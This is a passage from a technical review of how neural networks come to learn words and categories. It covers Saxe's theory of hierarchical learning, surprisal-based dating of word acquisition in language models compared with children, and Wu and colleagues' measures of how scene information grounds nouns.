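Saxe and colleagues proved that the order holds for a large class of data. They generated each property by a process like evolution, passing it down a family tree with a small chance of changing at each branch. Items with a more recent common ancestor therefore share more properties. In such data, the patterns that separate the main branches are always stronger than those that separate the smaller branches, so the network learns the broader distinctions first. If every category splits into four and each level adds the same amount of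 similarity, each level takes roughly twice as long to learn as the one above it.

The result accounts for an older simulation in which a nonlinear network learned about plants and animals. The network's internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Infants also seem to make broad distinctions before fine ones.

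Children learn names in a different order, usually "bird" before either "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming comes later than the infant distinctions, and that adults use some names more often than others. They also found tree-shaped data in which the middle level is strongest, because the categories at that level differ sharply from one another. This makes the theory more flexible but harder to refute with vocabulary data alone. A fair test would be to calculate the strength of each distinction from a learner's actual experience before looking at the order in which the words were learned.

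Some categories may never get a date. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden among many unrelated items and properties, and found that the network learns nothing about it unless its coherence C is greater than 1:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f).

The category contains Kₒ of the Nₒ items and K_f of the N_f properties. Its members have its properties with probability p, and properties occur elsewhere with probability q. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, so the network can't learn it, however long it trains on the same data.

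### Learning a fact later than a choice

The network can get worse at a fact before it gets better. Its output for whether a salmon can fly is a sum of contributions from the patterns. The pattern shared by all four items raises the output a little, because one of the four flies. Learning that a salmon is an animal raises it further, because one of the two animals flies. Only the contrast between canary and salmon lowers it. With the strengths above, the output rises from nearly 0 to about 0.38 at 2.6τ, then returns to 0. Children sometimes hold similar false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

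This gives one reason a learning curve can fall even though the training data never change. It is a poor explanation for the falling scores on "and" and "or" in CLEVR, because in the theory the false belief disappears once the network has learned the finer pattern, whereas the CLEVR models still had the problem at the end of training. The early dip and recovery that Zhou and colleagues found for "not" in OLMo 2 looks more like what the theory predicts, but nobody has derived it from patterns in that model's data.

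In the same example, the date also depends on the form of the probe. Suppose a researcher asks which of the two animals can fly. The first two patterns add the same amount to both outputs, so the answer depends only on the third and is right as soon as that pattern has any strength. At 1τ the pattern has less than 1% of its final strength, but the output is already higher for the canary. A researcher who waits for an output of 0.75 would date the same knowledge to about 3.5τ.

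A real network starts with random weights, so the patterns take some time to form, but they do so early in training. In *Silent Alignment*, the patterns' directions settle before their strengths grow. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that deep linear networks with tiny starting weights can classify inputs as the ideal solution would when the loss has barely fallen. A date based on accuracy can therefore be much earlier than one based on loss.

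### Beyond linear networks

The formula is exact only for special starting weights, but it works well as an approximation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, trained networks on 32 items with 1,000 properties from a five-level tree. They compared the predicted half-way times with simulations from 100 random starts and judged the fit reasonable. A nonlinear network with the tanh function in its hidden layer also followed the predicted curves closely, though they warned that this was "likely to be problem dependent".

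Whether a network learns in steps seems to depend on the problem and on the network. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, found learning in steps in networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), in convolutional networks, and in a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that lets language models weigh some words more than others. Networks with tanh units probably don't learn in steps in general, and large random starting weights make the steps disappear in most of the networks they studied. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that when a deep ReLU network begins training with small weights, the quickest way for it to move away from them is one in which a single pattern dominates the deeper layers.

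Zhang and colleagues also found that steps can have two causes. In linear networks, steps occur because patterns of different strengths are learned at different times. In simplified attention, they occur because the unit with the largest starting weights grows disproportionately fast. Their simplest illustration is a weight v that grows at a rate of v². If two such weights start at 0.010 and 0.005, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still below 0.01. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortened them in the attention network. If real attention layers behave the same way, the random seed could affect the dates even more than the linear theory suggests.

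The training method also matters. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that training on small random batches keeps the steps but makes each pattern take longer to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon, a newer method for updating weights, in which all the patterns grow at the same rate. The network finishes learning the weaker patterns first because they have less far to grow. The strong-before-weak order therefore depends on using ordinary gradient descent, and another method could reverse it on the same data.

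*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) makes a small change to the network by adding bias terms, which are adjustable numbers that don't depend on the input. The network then begins by learning the single answer that works best across all inputs. Such a model would favour the more common answer on a yes-or-no probe before it had learned any of the words.

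### What carries over to words and pictures

Language models have patterns of the same kind. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed a table of which words can follow which contexts. In a small set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is...", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. They extended the timing result to word prediction, but with squared error instead of the loss that language models normally use. Their models learned only from text.

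For models that learn from pictures and captions, *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that gradient descent on the CLIP loss amounts to a singular value decomposition of a table relating images to text. This suggests that these models also learn the strongest links between pictures and words first.

In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) traced where the hierarchy in such a model comes from. For a category such as "dog", they measured what share of unrelated concepts were at least as similar to it as its own least similar members, with an allowance for outliers. For raw pixels the average was 26.5%, compared with 51% when they shuffled the hierarchy, so pictures contain some of the structure before any training. In a trained CLIP model it was under 3%. The text side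 had little of this structure until training. The caption "dog" occurs with pictures of many breeds, and training pulls the word towards their average. Their proof concerns the end of training, and they measured only untrained and finished models, so their results don't show whether a model learns "animal" before "dog".

The theory fits some of the results on grounded models. Its S-shaped curve suggests a vocabulary spurt like that of Hill and colleagues' agent, although McMurray's simulation produces a similar shape by other means. In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025), learning time also shrinks as an input varies more, so rarer items take longer to learn when each item has its own input unit. That agrees with the effect of making "in front of" rare in CLEVR. The scores for "in front of" also varied more between runs once it was rare, as expected if random starting weights shift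 the learning dates of weak patterns more than those of strong ones.

These agreements are in direction only. Nobody calculated s or a₀ for those models, and their training breaks several of the theory's assumptions. The formula requires nearly uncorrelated inputs, but pictures of similar scenes are highly correlated. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that the exact solution holds for correlated inputs only if their patterns align with the patterns linking inputs to outputs. The formula also requires the network to start having learned almost nothing, but the CLEVR models started with ready-made visual features.

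Saxe and colleagues say that what a linear network can capture will "still barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition". They list context-dependent computation and the binding of items to roles in events among the things it leaves out, and function words need both. A linear network that receives a word and a scene as separate inputs can only add their contributions, so replacing "behind" with "in front of" changes its output by the same amount in every scene. But the right answer should change from "no" to "yes" in some scenes and from "yes" to "no" in others. The same problem arises with "and" and "or", because replacing one with the other should change the answer only when exactly one of the conditions holds.

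With a separate input unit for every combination of word and scene, the network could solve this by storing an answer for each combination. But a unit that was never active in training would keep its small random weights, so the network would have learned nothing about "behind" in a new scene.

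## Dating words by how well a model predicts them

Many studies date words by measuring, at successive checkpoints, how well a model that learns only from text predicts a word from the words around it. This method needs no scenes or questions and works for any word that is common enough in ordinary writing, so one study can date hundreds of words, whereas the CLEVR probes covered six. Researchers who work on grounded models have borrowed the method, but they have also objected that a model can become good at predicting "giraffe" without connecting the word to any animal.

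### From surprisal to a date

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word that actually occurs:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context).

If the model gives the word a probability of one half, the surprisal is 1 bit, and if it gives the word a probability of 1 in 1,024, the surprisal is 10 bits. Lower surprisal means a better prediction.

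Chang and Bergen worked out the procedure that later studies build on. They trained two recurrent networks and two transformers. One model of each kind sees only the words before the missing one, and the other sees the words on both sides. They then dated each word as follows:

1. They started from the 651 words on the checklist that parents fill in, and kept the 611 that the models store as a single vocabulary entry.
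2. For each word, they found up to 512 occurrences in text that the models had not trained on, each with at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of context.
3. At each of 208 checkpoints, they averaged the model's surprisal over those occurrences.
4. They fitted a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the averages, with training steps on a logarithmic scale.
5. They set a cutoff halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal the model ever reached for the word. The date is the step at which the fitted curve crosses the cutoff.

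One of the recurrent networks has a vocabulary of 30,004 entries, so uniform guessing would give the word "for" a probability of 1 in 30,004, which is a surprisal of 14.9 bits. The network's lowest average surprisal for "for" was 4.4 bits, so the cutoff is (14.9 + 4.4) / 2 = 9.65 bits. The cutoff is halfway in bits but not in probability. It corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 800, while the network's lowest average surprisal corresponds to about 1 in 21.

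The fitted curve has the form

s(x) = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^((x − m)/k)),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the step, u and l are the curve's upper and lower levels, m is its midpoint and k is larger for more gradual curves. With invented values of u = 16, l = 4.4, k = 0.35 and a midpoint at step 500, the curve crosses 9.65 bits at about step 580.

Tying the cutoff to chance and to the observed minimum avoids the implausible dates that the curve's midpoint can give. For the word "for", the data covered only the lower part of the curve, so the fit had an upper level of 156,753.5 bits. Its midpoint fell at 10^−9.6 steps, far less than one training step.

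One weakness of the cutoff is that it depends on how well the model eventually predicts the word. If a model's surprisal for a word never falls below 10.9 bits, the cutoff is 12.9 bits, a probability of about 1 in 7,600. An early date may then mean only that the cutoff was easy to reach.

### Frequency and concreteness

Chang and Bergen tried to explain the dates with five properties of each word: its frequency, its length, how concrete people judge it to be, the average length of the sentences it occurs in, and its word class. They did the same for the dates when children learn words, based on parents' reports.

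| | Text-only models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by frequency alone | 91% to 94% | 1% |
| Variance explained by all five properties | 92% to 95% | 43% |
| Concrete words | no significant effect | earlier |
| Longer words | earlier | later |
| Words from longer sentences | later in three of the four models | later |

The first words all the models learned included "a", "the" and "with", and the last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra". Children started with words such as "ball", "dog" and "woof". They learned "if" late, although it is one of the more common words in speech to them.

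Some of the contrast arises because the models trained on books and Wikipedia, where the word "popsicle" is rare. This can't explain the gap between 91% and 1%, because Chang and Bergen calculated frequencies separately for the models' text and for speech to children. Children also learned more frequent words earlier once the analysis included the other properties. The 1% hides this effect because function words are very common but children learn them late.

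The concreteness result is the most relevant to grounded models. Children learn concrete words early, but none of the four text-only models did. If concrete words were easier because of the sentences they occur in, the models should have learned them early too. Chang and Bergen therefore conclude that children learn words like "ball" early because they see and handle things, or because of how their concepts develop. This is a good reason to expect images to change the order in which a model learns words, although the experiment did not test that.

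### First frequencies, then word pairs

The learning curves also had a common shape. Early in training, the surprisal of many words moved towards the value it would have if the model ignored context and predicted each word according to its overall frequency. For "lollipop", this made the predictions worse than chance. A word that occurs once in a million words has a surprisal of 19.9 bits under a frequency-only model, compared with 14.9 bits at chance.

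To check the pattern on more than a few words, Chang and Bergen compared each model's predictions with two simple reference models. One used only word frequencies. The other used word pairs, meaning how often a word occurs next to its neighbour. They measured the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ (P(w) / Q(w)),

which is zero when the model's predictions Q match the reference P. All four models first approached the word frequencies. They then moved away from these but kept getting closer to the word-pair statistics, and later left those behind too. For a recurrent network, which reads words one after another, a phase of relying on neighbours is unsurprising. Nothing in a transformer's design favours neighbouring words at the start, so the phase probably comes from the task of predicting words.

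This sequence creates a problem for the dates of common words. Suppose one word in a hundred is "for". A model that knows only word frequencies then gives it a surprisal of 6.6 bits, well below the cutoff of 9.65. The halfway rule therefore counts "for" as learned when the model knows only that the word is common. The same applies to any word with a similar cutoff and a frequency above about 1 in 800. For such words, the close link between frequency and date is partly built into the measure. Most words on the checklist are rarer than that, and the model has to use context to reach their cutoffs.

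### Moving the cutoff

Chang and Bergen repeated their analysis with cutoffs at every 10% between chance and the minimum, and nearly every effect kept the same direction. The dates, however, change a great deal with the cutoff. On the invented curve for "for", a 50% cutoff gives step 580, 75% gives about step 1,350, and 95% gives about step 5,800.

That can change the outcome when researchers compare two ways of training. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) compared ordinary training with a method that adds feedback. After every three ordinary steps, the student model and a fully trained teacher model each continue the same sentence from its first five tokens. A third model estimates the stage of training at which each text would normally appear, and the student gets a higher reward for text that is advanced for its current stage. The student then learns from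 both continuations.

The researchers trained each version with five seeds for 10,000 steps. They fitted two joined sigmoids to each curve instead of one, because surprisal often levelled off at the frequency-based value before falling again. These are the average dates for common words on one of their two sets of training text:

| Cutoff | Ordinary training | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | step 870 | step 130 |
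| Average over cutoffs from 50% to 95% | step 1,510 | step 890 |

At the 50% cutoff, the model with feedback was almost seven times as fast as the one without. At the 95% cutoff it was no longer faster, and both versions ended with about the same vocabulary. Ma and colleagues conclude that feedback helps most in the early stages of learning a word. Common words can pass a 50% cutoff on frequency alone, so the model with feedback may have gained its lead partly by learning word frequencies sooner. The step count also overstates its advantage, because the teacher's sentences came from a model that had already trained for 100,000 steps.

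### Knowing where a word does not belong

Surprisal measures how well a model predicts a word only in sentences where the word occurs. A model that expected "chocolate" in too many places could still do well on those sentences. Shafiabadi and Wisniewski (2025), in *Beyond Surprisal*, therefore added a second score called anti-surprisal. It is also −log₂ P(word | context), but computed in a context where the word is out of place, such as "The sun sets ___ the horizon" for "chocolate". As a model learns a word, the word's surprisal should fall and its anti-surprisal should rise.

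The study followed 9,080 words through the checkpoints of one BERT model and fitted a straight line to each word's two scores over training. Both scores moved in the expected direction for 91.5% of the words, meaning that the model assigned the word a higher probability in the right places and a lower one in the wrong places. For 5.4%, the probability rose in both, and for 2.7%, it fell in both. For the remaining 0.4%, it fell in the right places and rose in the wrong ones.

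Nearly all the exceptions were rare words, with ten or fewer occurrences in the test text. Averages over so few sentences are noisy, so some of these curves may have gone the wrong way by chance. But 89% of the rare words behaved as expected, so rarity alone doesn't make a model fail. The straight lines also miss the start of learning, because there are no checkpoints between the untrained model and step 20,000.

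Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, extended the idea by comparing nine scores. Three are average surprisals over contexts where the word occurs, contexts where it doesn't, and all contexts. Three more use the same contexts but weight each one by how strongly the model itself associates it with the word (or with its absence). The last three measure how far the model's log-probabilities are from those of a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Using a reference model helps with contexts where the word doesn't occur but could also fit. For example, "big" could fit in a sentence where "large" occurs, and a good reference model gives "big" a fairly high probability there.

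Several of these scores rise and fall during training, so a cutoff could give more than one date or none. The researchers used a convergence rule instead. The date of a word is the earliest step t after which its score never again varies by as much as a small tolerance ε:

date = the smallest t such that |σ(s) − σ(s′)| < ε for all steps s and s′ from t onwards.

Suppose a word's scores at six checkpoints are 9.00, 6.10, 5.02, 5.06, 5.01 and 5.04. With the chosen tolerance, ε = 0.07, the word's date is the third checkpoint, because the scores from there on differ by at most 0.05.

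Some curves never settled, which left their words without a date. With stricter tolerances, this happened to up to half of the words in models trained on a small collection of speech to children. Even with ε = 0.07 and the largest training set (about 600 million words), one of the scores for wrong contexts did not settle for a quarter of the words in at least one of three seeds. The ordinary surprisal curves settled for every word.

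A convergence date, unlike a cutoff date, marks when a score stopped changing, whether or not the score was good by then. If a model never learned anything about a word, the word's score could be flat from the start and give a very early date. Convergence dates also depend on how training ends. Ficarra and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily, so the weights changed less and less and most scores would have settled eventually. This may be one reason surprisal in wrong contexts gave late and similar dates for all eight words they examined closely, from 0.88 to 0.94 on a scale of training time that runs up to 1. Ordinary surprisal gave the same words dates from 0.45 for "the" to 0.87 for "puzzle".

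### Is the order anything like children's?

Ficarra and colleagues compared all nine sets of dates with when children learn the words, using models trained on three collections of text. No correlation, positive or negative, was stronger than 0.31. Training on speech to children did not bring the models' order of learning closer to children's, but that collection was also the smallest, which may have cancelled any benefit.

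In their results, models learned abstract words earlier, the opposite of children. This is probably consistent with Chang and Bergen, who found no significant effect of concreteness, because abstract words tend to be more frequent. For the ordinary surprisal dates, frequency alone explained 61.4% of the variance and all five properties together explained 61.6%, so concreteness added almost nothing beyond frequency.

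The surprisal of a finished model can still help to predict when children learn words. Ficarra and colleagues point to a 2023 study of five languages in which it improved such predictions. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes an optional task, for models trained on limited data, that converts average surprisals into predicted ages in months. Such studies use a word's surprisal at the end of training, not when the model learned the word. Final surprisal and time of learning had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 in Chang and Bergen's models, but mostly because both depend on frequency. Controlling for frequency lowered the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.46, so a finished model can't replace a series of checkpoints for dating when a model learns a word.

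The curves differ in steepness as well as order. Frank's figures for acceleration in language models come from the slopes of these fitted sigmoids. In the notation above, the slope is 1 / (k · ln 10), so the invented curve for the word "for" has a slope of 1.24, close to what he found in real models. At that slope, a model needs about 35 times as much training to get from 10% to 90% of its eventual improvement. At the lowest slope he estimated for children, a child's chance of saying a word rises from 10% to 90% as the child's age increases by a factor of only 1.5.

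One objection to such comparisons is that later checkpoints often come from training on the same text again, while a child keeps hearing new sentences. Frank tested this objection by training 180 separate models, ten on each of 18 amounts of text between half a million and 24 million words. The slopes showed no acceleration in these models either.

### Word forms and settled embeddings

Good predictions in context can also hide gaps in what a model knows about the word itself. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) uses a test from psychology in which people tell real words from invented ones, such as "sending" from "monding". It compares models that read text letter by letter with models that read subwords, the word fragments that most language models use.

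On common words, the smallest subword model preferred the real word in 86.7% of pairs when the words appeared in a sentence, but in only 70.9% without context. The smallest letter-by-letter model scored about 98% with or without context. Letter-by-letter models learned to recognise words first and grammar later, whereas subword models improved on both at once. So how a model splits text can change the order in which it appears to learn things.

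The scoring may have exaggerated the gap. Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged surprisal over the pieces of each word. Suppose a real word is a single piece with a surprisal of 12 bits, and an invented one splits into three pieces with 14, 6 and 4 bits, for a total of 24. The model gives the real word about 4,000 times the probability of the invented one, but it fails the test because the invented word's average is 8 bits. Letter-by-letter models don't have this problem, because the real and invented words have the same number of letters.

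*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied word forms in much larger models, Pythia and OLMo 3. It tracked the probability of each ending in about thirty pairs, such as "I love books." and "I love book." In Pythia, the probabilities began to change by about 100 million tokens of training, and the preference for the right form levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the same words, began to approach their final state only well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, the preference also levelled off before the embeddings did, but the developers did not release checkpoints from early enough in training to show when either began to change.

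The researchers conclude that models master word forms before meanings, but their evidence about meaning is weak. They measured how similar a word's embedding was to its own embedding in the final checkpoint, which reaches 100% at the end of training whether or not the model has learned what the word means. Embeddings can also keep shifting as a group while the relations between words stay the same. The study does show that a model can choose the right form of a word long before its internal representation of the word settles. A test of meaning at the same checkpoints might give a date anywhere between those two points, or even earlier.

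### What good prediction leaves open

A text-only model may learn that "stripes" is a likely word after "The zebra has black and white". This teaches it something about zebras, or at least about what people write about them, but it cannot pick out a zebra or a stripe. Like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, it has only other words as clues to a word's meaning. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) makes this objection to Chang and Bergen's curves, calling them "less relevant to knowing word meanings".

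A model can also have learned a word's meaning and still predict the word badly. A model that recognises zebras in photographs may still have a high surprisal for "zebra" after "At the zoo we saw a", because many other animals would fit. Surprisal depends on how predictable the word is in its context as well as on what the model has learned about it. The halfway rule reduces this problem by comparing the model with its own best score, but better prediction still isn't evidence that the model has connected the word to what it refers to.

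Much of what looks like learning in these scores can come from counting short word sequences. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts from 16 children's homes and tested each model on speech from all the homes. They repeated the experiment with a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. The two methods gave largely similar results for which homes' speech was easy to predict from which other homes, with a correlation of 0.91 even after excluding tests on a model's own home.

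Prediction is still useful evidence, because text contains a great deal of information about meaning. Zhuang and colleagues mention research showing that people blind from birth acquire rich meanings for visual words. A surprisal date is reasonable evidence of when a model learned how a word relates to other words, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell what the word applies to.

### What images add

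If text doesn't connect words to the world, adding images should help a model learn them. Zhuang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned pictures. Some models received only the captions, and others also received features from a vision network trained without any text. The researchers tested how closely the models' word representations matched human judgements of which words are related, whether a trained probe could extract facts such as that apples are edible, and several other kinds of word knowledge.

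Images helped on those two tests only when the researchers split up the captions and used each word as a separate label for the picture, and even then almost only with small amounts of data. By about 50 million tokens, models trained on captions alone had caught up or moved ahead. When models received whole captions with the pictures, the pictures added little or made the results worse. One of these models judged the relations between words almost exactly as a text-only model did, which suggests that it made little use of the pictures.

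The gains depended on the type of word. Models with single-word labels came closer to human judgements for concrete words than for abstract ones, a difference that text-only models did not show. They did worse than text-only models on verbs, probably because still pictures contain little information about actions. They also did no better on sentences. In one test, a model had to prefer "Wear your shoes" to "Eat your shoes", and no model with pictures beat its text-only counterpart.

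A year later, the same researchers found a way to combine the two sources. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, trained a model to predict the next word and, at the same time, to match words with pictures. They applied the matching task only to the model's first layer, where each word could draw on no more than the two tokens before it. The total error was

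L = 0.3 · L(matching) + L(prediction).

This keeps the picture close to the individual word and lets the later layers use the rest of the sentence. The new models beat text-only models on word relatedness and on facts about words at every amount of data. They also improved slightly on the tests where pictures had not helped before, but only when the training sets were small.

The method also improved prediction of ordinary text without pictures. Mixing captioned pictures with plain text in training lowered perplexity on new text by around 5%. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal, so this amounts to about 0.07 bits per token. By comparison, the surprisal of "for" fell by 10.5 bits between chance and its minimum. The average over all tokens may hide larger gains for words that pictures can illustrate, but its small change means that an ordinary surprisal curve might reveal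 little about grounding.

Neither study dates individual words. Each point on their curves represents a separate model, trained on a different amount of data until its error on new text stopped improving, so the curves show how much data a model needs rather than when it learns a word during training. Bylinina's more recent models, which started some words with picture-based vectors, have checkpoints, but she tracked average accuracy on pairs of sentences, not the surprisal of single words.

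A researcher can test whether a prediction depends on the thing a word refers to by changing that thing and keeping the rest of the context the same. Wu and colleagues do this by comparing a word's surprisal after a matching scene with its surprisal after a different one.

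## Comparing matching and mismatching scenes, and looking inside the model

Wu and colleagues compared the model's behaviour on matching and mismatching scenes throughout training, then looked inside the model for the parts that carry information from the thing in the scene to the word. The behaviour and the internal parts give different dates for when the model learns a word's meaning.

### One sentence, two scenes

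The main training text was the annotated CHILDES transcripts. The model's vocabulary has separate entries for words in the notes and words in speech. In one example, the notes record that a child painted a picture of a horse, and the child says "My favorite animal is the horse." The model is trained only to predict the next word.

Each test item has a scene and an unfinished utterance. In the match condition, the scene is that the child asked for a new book, and the child's utterance is "I love this". The researchers record the probability that the model assigns to a spoken "book" as the next word. In the mismatch condition, "toy" replaces "book" in the scene, and they record the probability of "book" again.

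Wu and colleagues tested 100 common nouns from the checklist that parents fill in, with 10 templates for each. For each noun, they used each of the other 99 as a mismatch, so testing one checkpoint required 1,000 matching contexts and 99,000 mismatching ones.

Ma (2025) explains the choice of bland templates in a notebook on this project, whose web page carries the title of another post, *Test-Time Training Done Better*. An early template used "I love reading", which suggests "book" whatever the scene. It also put the scene word first, and language models tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is.

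The grounding information gain of a noun *v* is the difference in its surprisal between the two conditions, averaged over the templates *c* and the wrong nouns *u*:

G(v) = average of [ s(v | c, u) − s(v | c, v) ] = average of ln [ P(v | c, v) / P(v | c, u) ].

If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after the book scene and 0.05 after the toy scene, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (units of surprisal based on natural logarithms), which equals 2 bits. A gain of zero means the model predicts the word equally well after either scene. Anything that affects both conditions equally, such as the word's frequency, cancels out, so the gain is a much better measure of grounding than ordinary surprisal.

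The gain combines any increase in the word's probability from the matching object with any decrease from the mismatching one. Suppose the model would give "book" a probability of 0.10 with no object in the scene. Half of the 1.39 nats would then come from the book making "book" more likely, and half from the toy making it less likely. A third condition without an object would separate the two effects.

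Most of the mismatches are also easy. If a model couldn't tell horses from cows, "horse" would be as probable after a cow scene as after a horse scene. But the cow is only one of the 99 wrong things, so with the other probabilities as before, the gain would fall only from 1.39 to 1.37. A high gain therefore shows that the model has narrowed down what "horse" applies to, but not that it passes Harnad's test of calling a horse a horse and not a mule. In some mismatches the word can still fit the scene, because the list contains both "couch" and "sofa", and both "animal" and "dog". Reporting the gain separately for similar and dissimilar things would probably give each noun an early date and a later one, as with near and distant blocks in CLEVR.

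### Which models showed a gain

The researchers trained transformers with 4, 12 and 18 layers, two sizes of Mamba-2, and a four-layer LSTM, each with five seeds. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network that also keeps a running summary. The researchers saved 33 checkpoints up to step 20,000, every 500 steps for most of the first half and every 1,000 after that.

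In the transformers and Mamba-2, surprisal fell steadily in the match condition but soon levelled off at a high value in the mismatch condition. The gain grew because the models kept getting better at using the matching scene. The LSTM showed almost no difference between the conditions. Ma also reports a clear gain in 12-layer hybrids, which were transformers with Mamba-2 replacing either layers 4 to 7 or every second layer.

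Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to its design, since it compresses everything it has read and can't look up an earlier word by its content. That is plausible, but the scene in these tests ends only a few words before the prediction, which is a short distance for an LSTM to retain information. They tested only one size of LSTM, so the result is weak evidence about what LSTMs in general can learn.

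### How much does co-occurrence explain?

A model might do well on this test only because "book" in the notes and "book" in speech often occur close together. To check, the researchers divided the training text into chunks of 512 tokens and counted, for each noun, the chunks that contained both forms. At every checkpoint, they fit a linear regression of gain on the logarithm of this count and used its R² to measure how much of the variation in gain between nouns it explained.

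In the transformers and Mamba-2, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. Ma puts the turning point at about step 4,500 for the 12-layer transformer. In the LSTM, R² kept rising but the gain hardly grew. Wu and colleagues conclude that the transformers and Mamba-2 first rely on co-occurrence and later learn something richer.

The fall in R² is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because R² would also fall if co-occurrence determined only how soon a model learned each noun. For example, three nouns might have their two forms occur together in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chunks. If their gains early in training are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, R² is 1. If the gains later approach the same limit, reaching 2.8, 3.0 and 2.9, R² drops to 0.25, even though the model may have learned only from co-occurrence. For dating, the early peak may be more useful, since it suggests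 that nouns whose two forms often occur together get earlier dates.

The measure of co-occurrence is also loose. A chunk of 512 tokens can cover many turns of conversation, so the two forms count as occurring together even when hundreds of words apart. A count over a shorter distance might explain more of the gain.

Ma describes a more direct test that the paper leaves out. About a third of the data consists of chunks in which both forms of a word occur. The researchers retrained the 12-layer transformer after removing different shares of these chunks. The gap between the conditions shrank as they removed more, but a noticeable gap remained even after they removed them all.

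So a model can link two tokens that it has never encountered in the same chunk, probably through other words that occur with both. For example, if scenes with a horse often come with talk about saddles, and people who say "saddle" also tend to say "horse", then the noted "horse" and the spoken "horse" both tend to occur near "saddle". Direct pairing therefore can't explain the whole gain, but indirect associations within the text still might.

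The notebook also reports a reverse test, in which the model had to predict the scene word from speech. Surprisal rose throughout training in both conditions but stayed lower when the two words matched. Ma takes this as very weak evidence of a link that works both ways.

### Following the information through the layers

A transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. At every position, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. If a model uses the horse in the scene to predict the word "horse", some head probably has to carry information from the horse in the scene to the position just before the word.

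A large weight doesn't prove that the information matters, so Wu and colleagues used a measure called saliency. They multiplied each attention weight *A* by the rate at which the prediction error *L* would change if that weight changed, added up the results for all the heads in a layer, and took the absolute value:

I = | Σ A · ∂L/∂A |.

A weight of 0.6 contributes 0.3 if the rate is 0.5, but nothing if changing the weight wouldn't affect the error.

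In the 12-layer transformer, saliency from the thing to the word started weak and later rose sharply, most of all in layers 7 to 9. Ma dates the start of the rise to about step 4,500, when R² began to fall, and suggests that the two changes may be connected. The timing is some evidence for a link, but many things change in a model early in training, and nobody has tested whether either change causes the other.

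The researchers also fitted a tuned lens to each layer at different points in training, to see how well that layer's activations predicted the spoken word. The early layers still predicted it poorly at step 20,000. By step 10,000, surprisal had begun to drop markedly from layer 7 onwards. Because a tuned lens is itself trained, some of the improvement could come from the lens.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

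The researchers compared the heads they found with a mechanism from text-only models. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. A gather head first stores a summary of each answer option at the line break that follows it. An aggregate head then combines those summaries at the position where the model answers, giving the most weight to the right one.

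Very few heads do the gathering and aggregating. In a cut-down version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, switching off a single gather head reduced accuracy on the MMLU exam from 66% to 24%, about the level of guessing, and switching off a single aggregate head reduced it to 26%. Scores on tests that don't require answering with a letter stayed at 39%. Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in state-space models, although those models spread their attention more smoothly and needed more heads. This fits the grounding results, in which Mamba-2, a state-space model, also showed a gain.

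Wu and colleagues called a head an aggregate head in a given context if at least 30% of its saliency ran from the thing in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. They called it a gather head if at least 30% ran from earlier tokens to the thing. When the 12-layer model predicted "horse" after the scene with the painting, only head 8 of layer 7 was an aggregate head.

They then silenced the aggregate heads by setting their outputs to zero, and compared the effect with silencing an equal number of other, randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the surprisal of the spoken word at four checkpoints.

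| Step | Aggregate heads per context | Nothing silenced | Random heads silenced | Aggregate heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
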